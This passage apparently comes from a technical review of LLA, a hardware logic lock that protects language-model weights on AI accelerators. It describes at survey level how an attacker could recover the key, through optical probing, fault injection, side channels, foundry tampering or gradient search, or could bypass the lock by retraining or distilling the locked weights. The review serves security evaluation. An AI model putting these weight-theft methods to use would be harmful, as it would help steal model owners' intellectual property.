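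LLA doesn't use this kind of noise, so the attack doesn't carry over directly. But Saini and colleagues succeeded because they could choose the shuffle's inputs and observe its outputs. LLA relies on its ban on unauthorised models to prevent this.

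## What must the chip do, and can it keep the key secret?

Li and colleagues shuffle the neuron values in a *locking module*, a small circuit at the output of the systolic array. The circuit is simple, but keeping its key secret from someone who has physical access to the chip is much harder.

### The switching network

The module consists of identical units, each of which uses a Beneš network to reorder a fixed number of neighbouring output lanes. Li and colleagues illustrate a four-lane unit with six switches. A key bit of 0 could leave a switch's two values in place, and a key bit of 1 could swap them.

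The switches form three columns. In the first column, switch A takes lanes 1 and 2, and switch B takes lanes 3 and 4. In the second, switch C takes the upper outputs of A and B, and switch D takes the lower ones. In the third, switch E takes the upper outputs of C and D and feeds lanes 1 and 2, while switch F takes the lower outputs and feeds lanes 3 and 4. The table shows how the values 0.3, −1.2, 2.5 and 0.8 move through the network with the key 011010.

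| Switch | Key bit | Values in | Values out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3, −1.2 | 0.3, −1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2.5, 0.8 | 0.8, 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.3 |
| D | 0 | −1.2, 2.5 | −1.2, 2.5 |
| E | 1 | 0.8, −1.2 | −1.2, 0.8 |
| F | 0 | 0.3, 2.5 | 0.3, 2.5 |

The values leave in the order −1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 2.5. With the key 000000, they would have left in their original order.

A 16-lane unit works the same way, with seven columns of eight switches. An array with 128 output lanes has room for eight such units, which together use 448 key bits at a time. If the model has 2,048 protected neurons, their values leave the array in 16 rounds. The chip needs a new set of 448 bits for each round to use all 7,168 key bits. Li and colleagues don't describe the circuit that would store these bits and supply each set in turn.

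### Applying the key at the right moment

An accelerator does many other multiplications whose results must stay in order. The module therefore contains *trigger logic*, which normally sends the switches a default pattern that leaves every lane in place. When the array computes the step that involves the key matrix K, the trigger logic sends the key bits instead.

Results don't leave a systolic array all at once, so the trigger logic delays each lane to make all the values in a group reach the switches in the same clock cycle. In a typical weight-stationary array, each lane finishes one cycle after its neighbour, so the first lane of a 16-lane group is delayed by 15 cycles. In an output-stationary array, the finished sums stay in the grid until the chip shifts them out, and the delays depend on how it shifts them.

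A weight-stationary array may also need several passes to compute one result, adding up intermediate matrices as it goes. LLA applies the same key to each intermediate matrix, which works because shuffling two lists the same way and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and then shuffling.

Li and colleagues say the design does not depend on a particular compiler or accelerator. The trigger logic still needs a signal when the array reaches the key matrix. They mention a lightweight control unit for this, but don't explain how it recognises the matrix or say whether the user's software can influence it.

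### What the lock costs

Li and colleagues report that LLA with 7,168 key bits adds less than 0.1% to the model's computation, measured in floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). Almost all the extra operations must come from the rotation R, since moving a value to another lane takes no arithmetic. The count therefore leaves out the switching network, the only part of LLA that needs new hardware.

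Li and colleagues did not fabricate a chip, and they give no measurements of silicon area, power or clock speed. The switches probably take up little room, since eight units contain 448 of them, compared with 16,384 processing elements in a 128-by-128 grid. Delay registers and key storage would take up more room, as would any circuit that checks which model is running.

### Where to keep the key

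Li and colleagues suggest five places for the key: tamper-proof memory, a trusted platform module (a security chip that guards keys), a physical unclonable function, the configuration file of a reprogrammable chip, or a camouflaged layout, in which circuits that look alike do different things. A separate security chip has to send the key to the accelerator over wires that an attacker might tap. A camouflaged layout fixes the key at manufacture, so every chip made from it has the same key.

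Some kinds of memory are easier to read than others. According to *The Key is Left under the Mat*, by Rahman, Tajik and colleagues, flash memory is hard to read even with sophisticated equipment because it stores each bit as trapped electric charge. An electron microscope can show the state of electronic fuses, which many chips use for permanent settings. Optical techniques can read battery-backed memory, and physical unclonable functions have also proved vulnerable to them.

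Even perfect storage wouldn't be enough, because the key has to leave it to be used. A locked circuit malfunctions whenever the key is missing, so the key sits in ordinary registers for as long as the chip is running. *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) contrasts this with a cryptographic chip, which can fetch its key when needed and erase the copy soon afterwards.

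LLA needs its key for only one step in each pass through the model, so a careful designer could clear the registers between uses. This would help only a little, because whoever has the chip can run the same prompt repeatedly, and the key has to return to the switches each time.

### Reading the key with light

Rahman and colleagues assumed that the key memory was secure and read the key from the registers instead. They attacked a reprogrammable chip built with 28-nanometre technology. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip, and the reflected light varies as they switch.

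The researchers restarted the chip repeatedly at a fixed rate. A register that loaded a 1 at every restart flickered at that rate, while a register that loaded a 0 stayed dark. To find which registers held the key, they changed the circuit's inputs and looked for registers whose contents stayed the same. They recovered all 32 key bits from a standard test circuit with 596 gates. They estimated that an attacker without the chip's layout would need at most eight working days on a rented microscope, at a cost of less than $20,000.

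An AI accelerator should be harder to attack. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) points out that diffraction limits the detail that optical probing can resolve, so probing will be difficult on irregular logic in the newest chips. Designers can also hide the key gates by packing them closely together. LLA loses some of this protection because its locking module is a row of identical units beside a large, regular grid, so an attacker would know where to look.

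The attacker may not need to read every bit. *CLAP Attack* used optical probing to determine 60.6% of the key bits in its test circuits and partly determine another 10.3%. A SAT attack then found the correct key in under 30 minutes. A SAT attack on a language model isn't practical, but LLA permutes each group separately, so the switch settings of one unit reveal that group's order regardless of the other keys.

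Attackers can also exploit a chip's test circuitry. Chips commonly contain *scan chains*, which link registers so that the manufacturer can check them. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Saavedra, Herfurth and colleagues, 2024) describes how optical probing of these chains can expose sensitive data.

### Forcing errors

An attacker can also learn the key by deliberately making the chip malfunction. *ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking* (2020) describes a way to recover the key one bit at a time. The attacker first forces every key line to 1 and records the circuit's output for a carefully chosen input, then lets a single line carry its real value. That key bit is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if it changes. This works even on locks that resist the SAT attack, because the attacker never has to search through combinations of bits.

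The same idea might work on LLA. If an attacker could force one switch to pass its values straight through, a change in the model's output would show that the switch normally swaps them. Nobody appears to have tried this, and hitting one switch among hundreds would take great precision.

*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) shows how precise such attacks have become. Plin recovered a 128-bit test secret from the permanent memory of an RP2350, a small processor made by Raspberry Pi. A setting stored in eight copies to guard against faults had disabled the chip's debugging interface, but a single register could override that setting while the chip was running. Plin roughly located the register by photographing the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch. A laser scan of about 0.006% of the chip's logic area then found two spots where a pulse would turn debugging back on.

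The chip's software still blocked access to the secret at startup, so Plin restarted the chip in a rescue mode that never runs that software, restored debugging with the laser, and read the secret. After calibration, restoring debug access took as little as five seconds. The equipment cost about $250,000, and the experiment covered only one chip.

The RP2350's designers protected the stored rule carefully but left the register that enforced it exposed. The chip is far simpler than an AI accelerator, but any chip could have this weakness. An accelerator would have it if it kept its key in very secure memory but relied on one register to control the key's release.

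### Listening to power and radiation

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation vary with the data it processes. An attacker can predict this variation for each possible value of a secret and see which prediction best fits the measurements. Engels and colleagues cite experiments in which such an attack recovered more than half of a 32-bit key from circuits with randomly placed key gates. Better placement made the attack less effective.

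Li and colleagues say that LLA resists probing and various side-channel attacks because there are only delay registers between the array and the locking module, and because the chip follows the same pattern of steps whatever the key is. The fixed pattern should rule out attacks that measure how long a computation takes. It doesn't rule out power analysis, because the wires behind a switch carry different values depending on whether the switch swaps them. Having only delay registers before the locking module doesn't address this difference, and Li and colleagues report no side-channel measurements.

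*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI accelerators are usually difficult targets. Many elements compute at once, so the attacker measures a mixture of their signals. The attacker often doesn't know the model's structure, and has to recover a huge number of weights instead of a 128-bit or 256-bit key. One attempt to extract weights from a commercial accelerator did not fully succeed even with very basic networks.

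LLA removes two of these obstacles. The structure and the weights are public, and the only secret is a few thousand bits. The attacker can also calculate the values that enter each unit. Each output lane of a 16-lane unit carries one of 16 known values, so the attacker would have only 16 predictions to compare per lane. The remaining obstacle is noise from the rest of the chip. It could be severe, and only measurements on real hardware could show how well it hides the key.

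Such measurements are scarce. Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK* classified research on extracting models from hardware and defending against extraction. About 64% of that research dealt with devices that compute one step at a time, whereas accelerators compute in parallel. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have now physically attacked language-model systems too, though mostly software running on ordinary chips.

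### Tampering at the factory and copying the PUF

LLA's threat model leaves out the chip maker and its foundry. Jain, Zhou and Guin (2019), in *TAAL*, showed how a foundry could defeat any lock that relies on a stored key. The foundry adds a few gates that detect a rare combination of input values and then make the chip output key bits in place of its normal result. There are too many possible combinations for the designer to test them all, and the foundry can also require the combination to appear several times in a row. Once the owner has loaded the keys, anyone who knows the combination can extract them.

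A physical unclonable function doesn't store a key for the foundry to leak, but the chip still has to send the derived key to the switches, where the extra gates could read it. Engels and colleagues also describe how a foundry can alter a single wire with the tools it uses to repair defects in its masks, the templates for printing chips. If a foundry tied the function's output to a fixed value, every chip would have the same secret instead of a unique one.

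An outsider could instead collect many challenges and responses from a chip and train a model to predict the rest. This is possible with a delay-based function, such as the one Pan and colleagues used, because its responses follow a pattern that machine learning can pick up from enough examples. The defence is to keep the responses inside the chip, where the locking circuit uses them, and, after the owner has read them during initial setup, to close the interface used to do so.

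### Can the chip refuse other models?

LLA relies on its ban on unauthorised models but has no mechanism to enforce it, so the discussion below is reasoning about what enforcement would require.

The owner could attach a digital signature to each locked model, a code that only the owner can produce but any chip can check. The chip would apply its key only to signed models and run everything else with the default pattern, so the customer could still use the chip for other work. However, a large model's weights sit in memory outside the processor, and Lee and colleagues note that an attacker who taps the connection to that memory can alter the data in transit. The attacker could wait for the chip to verify the real weights and then substitute others. To prevent this, the chip would have to check the weights every time it read them, which would add the kind of overhead that locking is supposed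 to avoid.

Checking the weights also leaves the instructions unprotected. An accelerator runs the operations its software sends, one matrix at a time. A customer who controls that software could skip the early part of a signed model and feed numbers of their choice into the step before the shuffle. The chip would therefore have to verify the sequence of operations as well, and the trigger logic would have to ignore any request to apply the key outside a verified sequence.

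### Can the chip hide the values around the shuffle?

A customer who only runs the authorised model may still be able to find the key. The customer can calculate the values before the shuffle, and if they can also see the values afterwards, they only have to compare the two lists.

In the four-lane example, the attacker calculates 0.3, −1.2, 2.5 and 0.8 and finds −1.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 2.5 in memory. The first value must have moved to lane 3, the second to lane 1, the third to lane 4 and the fourth to lane 2. If two values in a group were equal, the attacker couldn't tell which was which, but the values for another token would usually settle it. The attacker could then put the published rows of W_down into the right order, and the model would run on any chip. Li and colleagues did not test this attack, but nothing in the mathematics of LLA would prevent it.

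Whether the key stays secret therefore depends on where the chip stores the shuffled values. In Minitron 4B, a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces about 75 megabytes of them if each takes two bytes. Lee and colleagues explain that accelerators use external memory for intermediate results that don't fit on the chip. A chip could avoid using external memory for these values by handling a few tokens at a time, but its designers would have to build in this behavior and prevent software from overriding it.

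External memory is not a safe place for secrets. Jain and colleagues, who designed CloakLM, point out that a graphics chip's memory holds data unencrypted even when confidential computing, a form of hardware isolation, is switched on. The isolation controls which programs may read the memory, so someone with physical access might get around it. They also cite TunnelS, an attack that copies a graphics chip's memory over its connection to the host when the connection is idle, without interrupting the model. They are concerned about stolen weights, but the same memory can hold intermediate values. A customer running LLA on its own machine may be able to read those values without an attack, since developers routinely inspect intermediate values with ordinary debugging tools.

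Hiding only the shuffled values may not be enough, because the FFN's output depends on them. Suppose Minitron 4B has 2,048 protected neurons. The attacker can calculate what the unprotected neurons contribute to the output and subtract it. That leaves 3,072 output numbers, each a known weighted sum of the 2,048 shuffled values. With more equations than unknowns, the attacker could in principle solve for the shuffled values from a single token and match them as before. Rounding might cause some matches to fail, but more tokens should help. To prevent this attack, the chip would have to hide the FFN's output too, and every later block works on a vector that contains that output.

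TransLinkGuard addresses part of this problem by covering the values with noise, but this is slow. In tests by Saini and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, the first word of a reply took 187 seconds with fresh noise, compared with 3.61 seconds with the reusable noise that they broke. LLA does the shuffle and the multiplication on one chip, so it could omit the noise if none of these values left the chip. The accelerator would then be considerably more closed than the general-purpose hardware that Li and colleagues designed the lock for.

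### One key or many?

Most circuit locks use the same key on every chip of a given design. Engels and colleagues distinguish this *internal key*, which operates the lock, from the *chip key*, which the owner loads into each chip. The two can differ if a *key preprocessor* on the chip turns the chip key into the internal key.

In one proposal, the chip XORs its chip key with the response of a physical unclonable function to recover the internal key. If the internal key is 1011 and a chip's response is 0110, the owner loads 1101 as the chip key. A chip whose response is 0011 needs 1000 instead. EPIC uses public-key encryption. Each chip generates its own key pair, and the owner encrypts the internal key so that only that chip can decrypt it. In both cases, a chip key copied from one chip is useless in another.

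For a circuit, this limits the damage from a leak, because a thief who learns the internal key still can't activate surplus chips. It protects a model's owner much less. A thief who has LLA's internal key can reorder the published rows once to produce an unlocked model, and every copy of that model can run anywhere, without a licensed chip.

Li and colleagues don't say whether all licensed chips would share a key. If the owner publishes one file for everyone, the chips must share at least the internal key. The owner could instead give each customer a file with its own secret order, so that one customer's chip would be no use for running another's file. But all the files contain the same model, so a thief who extracts any one of the keys gets the model. More customers would therefore mean more chips that a thief could attack to get it.

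Potluri and Koushanfar cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, far more than the $20,000 that Rahman and colleagues estimated or the $250,000 for Plin's equipment. Extracting a key from a modern accelerator would probably cost more than either. But even at $25 million, a hundred times the cost of Plin's equipment, it would be much cheaper for a thief than training a model like GPT-4.

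Reusing keys would make the loss greater. Li and colleagues describe a licensed accelerator as giving access to "all current and future services" from the model's owner. If this means one permanent key, extracting it once would unlock every model locked with it, including ones not yet released. It would be safer to use a new internal key for each model and send it, encrypted, to each paying customer's chip. The chip would then need writable key storage and a secure way to receive updates, and the published design includes neither.

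### Taking a licence back

Li and colleagues don't describe a way to revoke a licence. A customer that has the locked file and a chip with a permanent key can stop paying and keep using the model, or sell the chip together with the licence.

Delivering new keys in encrypted form would let the owner exclude a customer from future models, but not from those it already has. The owner would need keys that expire to end access to an existing model. The chip could erase its key after a set period unless it received a signed renewal, but it would need a clock that the customer couldn't stop or turn back. It would also have to contact the owner periodically, which might be unacceptable to a customer that runs the model on its own premises to keep its systems isolated. Expiring keys also wouldn't prevent the use of a model that someone had already unlocked.

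## How well did the lock hold when its designers attacked it?

Li and colleagues ran their locked models with random wrong keys to measure the damage, then tried to recover the right key. They report that LLA passed both tests, but the attacks were small and left out some obvious improvements.

### The models and the locks

Li and colleagues tested the lock on four language models from Minitron, a family that Nvidia made by pruning larger models and training the smaller versions to match the originals. They measured performance with perplexity and with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

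| Model | FFN type | Token vector | FFN neurons | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | standard | 3,072 | 9,216 | 54.6% | 5.44 |
| Minitron 8B | standard | 4,096 | 16,384 | 60.9% | 3.14 |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B Width | gated | 3,072 | 9,216 | 58.2% | 4.32 |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | gated | 4,096 | 11,520 | 65.2% | 1.73 |

The designers protected between 256 and 8,192 neurons in one block of each model, usually in groups of 16. The keys were therefore between 896 and 28,672 bits long.

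Pruned models may be unusually easy to damage, because pruning removes some of the redundancy that lets a large model tolerate errors. A wrong key might therefore do less harm to an unpruned model of the same size.

### What wrong keys did

For each setting, Li and colleagues averaged results over 10 random keys. LLA made all four models unusable in every setting, including those with only 256 protected neurons. HPNN caused only slight damage in most settings.

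To find out which part of LLA mattered, its designers changed one part at a time and tried 100 random keys on Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B.

| Lock | Effect of random keys |
|---|---|
| Full LLA | Serious damage with every key |
| Another block locked | Little damage |
| Other neurons protected | Little damage |
| No rotation | Some keys left performance fairly high |
| Sign flips instead of shuffles | Serious damage with every key |

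LLA's advantage over HPNN before any attack therefore comes mainly from choosing the right block and neurons. Sign flips also disable the model when applied to the same blended values, and they need only one key bit per neuron, while shuffles in groups of 16 need 3.5. The extra bits are worthwhile only if shuffles are harder to attack.

### How the designers searched for the key

In the gradient attack, Li and colleagues searched directly for the order within each group, which worked better than searching for the settings of individual switches. They represented each group's order as a 16-by-16 grid of adjustable numbers, with a softmax function applied to each column. They adjusted 4,096 numbers when 256 neurons were protected, and 131,072 numbers when 8,192 neurons were protected.

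They adjusted these numbers with Adam, a standard training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.03. With an oracle, they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

P is the oracle's probability distribution over next tokens, Q is the locked model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another and is zero only when the two are identical. Without an oracle, the designers minimised cross-entropy, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token of a text.

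The genetic attack scored candidate keys with the same divergence. Each mutation swapped two neurons within a group. Crossovers combined whole groups from two candidates, so a correctly ordered group could survive intact.

Li and colleagues stopped every run after 7,200 seconds and reported the best of three attempts. The attacks changed only the key, not the published weights, so they don't test what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model.

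### What the attacks recovered

For LLA, fidelity is the share of protected neurons that the attacker returns to their original positions. A random ordering of 16 neurons puts one in its original position on average, so guessing gives a fidelity of 6.25%.

| Protected neurons | Expected from guessing | Highest fidelity reported |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 neurons (6.25%) | at most 86%, or about 220 neurons |
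| 8,192 | 512 neurons (6.25%) | at most 38%, or about 3,113 neurons |

The attacks recovered much more of the key than guessing would, even with the largest lock. Some models worked better than others after the attacks, but longer keys consistently gave better protection. Larger groups also helped, but required more key bits per neuron.

Gradient search consistently beat genetic search, so Li and colleagues used it for most of their tests. Attacks with an oracle beat those without one when other settings were the same. This makes sense because an oracle reveals the probability of every possible next token, while a text shows only which token came next.

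Sign flips held up worse. Li and colleagues replaced each key bit with a tanh function and ran the gradient attack again. On Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B Width, they recovered the entire key under several settings. This version still had the rotation, so blending the neurons' values was not enough to stop gradient search. The shuffle seems to make the key harder to find, which justifies its extra bits.

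Li and colleagues take the fidelity figures as evidence that an attacker cannot restore the original model, but fidelity is a poor guide to how well a model works. Suppose the rotation spreads one large outlier over 256 positions, and the attacker misplaces 36 of them at random. About 18 positions then get a value with the wrong sign. The outlier regains about 86% of its value, but each of the other 255 neurons typically gains an error of about 3% of the outlier. If the outlier is a thousand times larger than the other neurons' values, these errors are about 30 times larger than those values and could still ruin the model.

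If the attacker had confused only values of the same sign, the attack would have recovered the outlier intact, but the fidelity would still have been 86%. The attacked model's MMLU score and perplexity are therefore better measures than fidelity of whether the lock held.

### A small budget and a simple attack

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that LLA "can withstand a broad range of oracle-guided key optimization attacks". They tested two kinds of search, with three attempts of up to two hours each, or at most six hours, on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card.

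The same group had needed nearly two hours to recover a 196-bit HPNN key on the same type of card. They gave each attack on LLA only slightly more time, although its shortest key was more than four times as long and the models had billions of weights.

The time limit also makes the benefit of longer keys harder to interpret. With 8,192 protected neurons, the gradient search had 32 times as many numbers to adjust as with 256, but no more time. Fidelity may have been lower partly because the search had not finished. A record of how fidelity changed during each run would help show whether it had, but Li and colleagues report only the final results.

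In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue that a meaningful security claim must state the attacker's budget, including time, equipment and number of queries. They also want designers to test a defence against attackers who adapt to it, because the failure of a naive attack proves little. Li and colleagues state the time and equipment for their attacks on LLA, but not the number of queries to the oracle.

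An attacker could improve the gradient search in at least two ways. One is to change how it turns the adjustable numbers into an order. The softmax makes each column add up to 1 but does not constrain the rows, so two positions can end up with the same value. Suppose the columns for a group of three positions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Taking the largest number in each column puts the first value in positions 1 and 2 and leaves out the second value. An assignment algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one match overall, would keep the three values in their original order. Li and colleagues describe no step that resolves such duplicates.

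The other improvement is to correct the result afterwards. When Li and colleagues attacked HPNN in 2024, learning alone barely beat guessing on their two largest networks. Tests and corrections then gave them the full key. Without those steps, HPNN would have looked secure.

An attacker on LLA could start from the best order the gradient search found, swap pairs of neurons within each group, and keep any swap that brings the output closer to the oracle's. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, so a lock with 256 neurons has 1,920 swaps to test. Testing each one once would take 32 minutes at one second per trial. This might not fix everything, since several errors can mask one another, but it is an obvious next step. The genetic attack makes similar swaps, but Li and colleagues don't report starting it from the gradient attack's result.

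### Would a geometric attack fail?

Li and colleagues did not test LLA against a *geometric attack*, which exploits the points where neurons switch on or off, though they used one on HPNN. They argue that it would fail because such attacks do not work on layers wider than their input, and the whole key acts on the FFN's intermediate layer, which is wider than the token vector entering it. They add that a geometric attack has to separate the key bits, but the rotation makes them depend on one another.

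The designers' own results weaken the argument about width, because the 2024 attack combined several methods to recover the full keys of ResNet18 and the vision transformer, which also widen in places. The neuron wiggle, Canales-Martínez and colleagues' technique for finding signs, also works on wide layers.

Width also matters less for LLA than for HPNN, because the attacker doesn't have to isolate one neuron at a time. If the attacker could see the FFN's output, they could in principle solve for the key even with 8,192 protected neurons. The permutation matrix G would have 131,072 unknown entries within its groups, and each token in Minitron 4B gives 3,072 linear equations in those entries. G is the same for every token, so 43 tokens would give more equations than unknowns.

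The real obstacle is that the attacker sees only the oracle's logits. The blocks in between are nonlinear, so the attacker can't solve the equations directly, but gradient search can make progress because the attacker knows all the blocks' weights. Li and colleagues' argument about width doesn't rule out a better method that works back through these blocks.

The sign-flip version of LLA also used this rotation, yet the gradient attack recovered its entire key on one model. That attack adjusts all the key bits together, so it doesn't need to separate them. The designers' argument about the rotation's effect on the key bits may therefore be right for the 2024 attack in its original form, but an attack designed for LLA might still work.

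### What outsiders have found

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent attack on LLA or repeated its experiments. In their November review, Oesch and colleagues discuss hardware locking through HPNN and the 2024 attack on it, but do not mention LLA. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that the lock is secure, because the LLA paper came out in the AAAI proceedings only in March, and the attack that recovered HPNN's keys came four years after HPNN was published.

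Researchers have since broken several related schemes that, like TransLinkGuard, let an untrusted graphics chip compute with disguised weights. Wang and colleagues designed one of these, ArrowCloak, to stop their own attack on earlier schemes. It scales each column of weights, adds a different multiple of one shared secret vector to each, and shuffles the columns. In their tests, their attack on ArrowCloak did only slightly better than an attacker who ignores the disguised weights. They also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies.

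In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found faults in both the argument for ArrowCloak's security and the scheme itself. The designers had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but they had only rewritten their own problem to look like it. Liu and colleagues then used the shared vector to undo the disguise. They recovered 99.92 to 100% of the shuffled order without querying the protected model, and their copies of three classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs.

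Zhou and colleagues complain that designers often declare a scheme secure after showing that a few obvious attacks fail. They attacked five published schemes, including ArrowCloak, and a combined scheme that generalises them. The copies they made averaged about 90% accuracy on a set of classification tasks, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the original weights and 62.5% for one who ignored the disguised weights. They also proposed a stronger scheme, but acknowledge that they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to it.

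These attacks need a public model from which the owner fine-tuned the protected one, so they don't carry over directly to LLA. But many companies build their models this way, and a similar attack on LLA would be simple. The attacker would compare the two models' up-projections to find how the owner reordered the neurons, then apply the same reordering and rotation to the public model's down-projection. Each locked row would then have only 16 possible counterparts, and the attacker would match the rows in each group by similarity. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the right matches should be easy to identify. This could reveal the key without an oracle or gradient search.

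Nobody appears to have tried this on LLA. It would not work on a model that the owner trained from scratch and never released unlocked, because the attacker would have no similar model to compare it with.

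## Can the model be restored without the key?

An attacker doesn't have to find the key to get a working model. LLA leaves the weights correct everywhere except in one feed-forward network, so the attacker can try to repair that network and then run the model on any chip. They could retrain the locked weights or train new ones in their place. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, the attacker could also copy the corresponding weights from the public model.

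### Retraining with a wrong key

The attacker could choose any wrong key and fine-tune the weights until the model works with it. On an ordinary chip, the attacker would leave the neuron values in the order they arrive and adjust the weights to suit that order. Li and colleagues write that training with a wrong key "can be more costly than training from scratch", and they expect LLA's obfuscation to protect against fine-tuning. However, they report no fine-tuning experiments on their four models.

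The same group had earlier said something similar about HPNN, based on tests by HPNN's designers. But an HPNN key affects neurons in several layers, while LLA's key affects a single FFN, so the result may not apply to LLA.

Tests of related schemes give the claim some indirect support. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models disguised by six other schemes, using 1% of the training data. Over ten combinations of model and task, accuracy averaged 40 to 41%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning an ordinary public model on the same data gave 62.5%, so damaged weights can be a worse starting point than generic ones. However, these attacks used very little data and retrained damaged and undamaged weights alike.

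An attacker who knows which weights are wrong can retrain only those. According to *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), this defeats schemes that disguise only a few weights. With LLA, the attacker knows which weights are wrong, because only the protected neurons' rows of W̃_down are out of order. In Minitron 4B with 2,048 protected neurons, those rows hold about 6.3 million weights, less than 0.2% of the model. Retraining them would probably take no more compute than training all four billion weights from scratch.

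The attacker also doesn't need a valid key. The gradient search that Li and colleagues tested trains a grid of numbers for each group, then rounds it to an exact order of neurons. An attacker with their own hardware could skip the rounding, multiply the trained grids into W̃_down and continue fine-tuning. This might produce a working model even if the search had put most neurons in the wrong place, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

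### Replacing the locked weights

Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power could use *distillation* to replace the whole protected block. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) distinguishes white-box distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's logits or internal vectors, from black-box distillation, where it learns only from the teacher's output tokens. Here the teacher would be the oracle, and the student would be the locked model with a new part in place of the protected block.

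That new part can be much smaller than a block. The attacker can already calculate every neuron's value, so they can drop the rotation and the shuffle altogether and compute

Y = σ(X W̃_up) V,

where V is a new down-projection. The ideal V is Pᵀ W_down, the original matrix with its rows in the published order of the neurons. The rows for unprotected neurons are already public, so only the others are missing. The output also depends linearly on V, which makes it easier to learn than a whole FFN.

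Researchers often speed up transformers by replacing parts of them. *TOAST* (2024) reports replacing the final block of DeiT-S, an image classifier, with a linear map, which lowered its accuracy only from 73.85% to 73.78%. But LLA locks an early block that the model depends on heavily, so a replacement for that block has to be more accurate.

The attacker also has less information than these researchers. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) explains that a replacement for an attention layer only has to reproduce what the original layer does to its inputs. A developer who has the original can compare the two directly. LLA's attacker normally sees only the oracle's final output, so they have to backpropagate the error through all the later blocks. If they could read the locked FFN's output from the chip's memory, they could find V by ordinary linear regression.

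Two projects suggest how much training this might take. *Puzzle* (2024), from Nvidia, replaces blocks throughout large language models with faster ones. The new models needed at most 45 billion training tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama-70B, and kept 98.4% of the original benchmark accuracy. *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) replaces some layers of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and fine-tunes each resulting version for 2,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 16 million tokens.

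When nearly all the weights are frozen, training takes about four operations per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and two to carry the error signal back. The table applies this to a four-billion-weight model, assuming a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second and rents for $1 an hour.

| Training length | Operations | Time on one card | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
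| 16 million tokens | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 hours | under $2 |
| 45 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 167 days | about $4,000 |

For a model with 70 billion weights, the longer training would cost about $70,000. These figures exclude the cost of the oracle's replies. At $1 per million tokens, a cloud service would charge between $16 and $45,000 for them, while an attacker with a licensed chip would pay only to run the chip. The attacker could also train V to predict ordinary text, which requires no oracle.

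The estimates vary widely, and the lowest may be too low, because neither project had to rebuild the source of a model's outliers without seeing the original layer. But LLA's attacker needs to replace only one matrix, and the replacement can be as large as the original. Puzzle needed replacements in many blocks, and they had to be faster than the originals. Even the higher estimates are small compared with the cost of training a large model.

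An owner could lock more blocks to make replacement harder. But Li and colleagues put the whole key in one block because they expected this to make the key harder to find, so defending against replacement and defending against key search require opposite designs. Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, had a similar problem with small image classifiers. When they locked a single layer, the attacker's accuracy rose with the number of queries until it levelled off. They could not find a set of weights small enough to lock with little overhead but large enough to withstand distillation.

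### Copying the whole model from its answers

An attacker can also train a new model on the oracle's answers without using the locked weights. No lock on the weights can prevent this, so Grailoo and colleagues tried to make the answers less useful for training another model.

Their best method reduces the precision of the scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities. Suppose three labels have scores of 4.0, 2.7 and 2.2, which give probabilities of about 70%, 19% and 11%. Rounding the scores down to 4, 2 and 2 changes the probabilities to about 79%, 11% and 11%. The top label stays the same, but a student can no longer learn that the second label was more likely than the third.

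In tests on five networks, this lowered the accuracy of stolen copies by at least 15%, and by at least 40% for one network that read house numbers. The copies were most accurate when the defence was to show only the top label, or the top three with their probabilities. This suggests that returning only text may not protect a language model well.

Rounding the logits would be even less useful when the customer has the chip. LLA leaves the model's last layers public and unlocked, so a customer who controls the software can read the logits before they are rounded.

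Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can copy a model from its answers even if the model never leaves the owner's server. They therefore judge a protection scheme by how much the exposed weights help an attacker who can already query the model. Li and colleagues made no such comparison for LLA. The locked file probably helps a lot, since it spares the attacker from training more than 99% of the weights.

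### Hiding weights from an untrusted graphics chip

Schemes that combine a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an ordinary graphics chip have faced much more testing than LLA. Many TEEs are too small and slow to run a language model on their own. Saini and colleagues calculate that one down-projection in Llama 3 8B takes 224 megabytes as 32-bit integers, while some TEEs have only 128 megabytes of memory.

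The TEE therefore does only the computationally light steps, such as normalisation and activation functions, and gives the graphics chip a disguised weight matrix W̃. The graphics chip multiplies the inputs X by W̃, and the TEE converts the result into the correct product, XW. This works like a lock, with the TEE doing the job of LLA's switching network.

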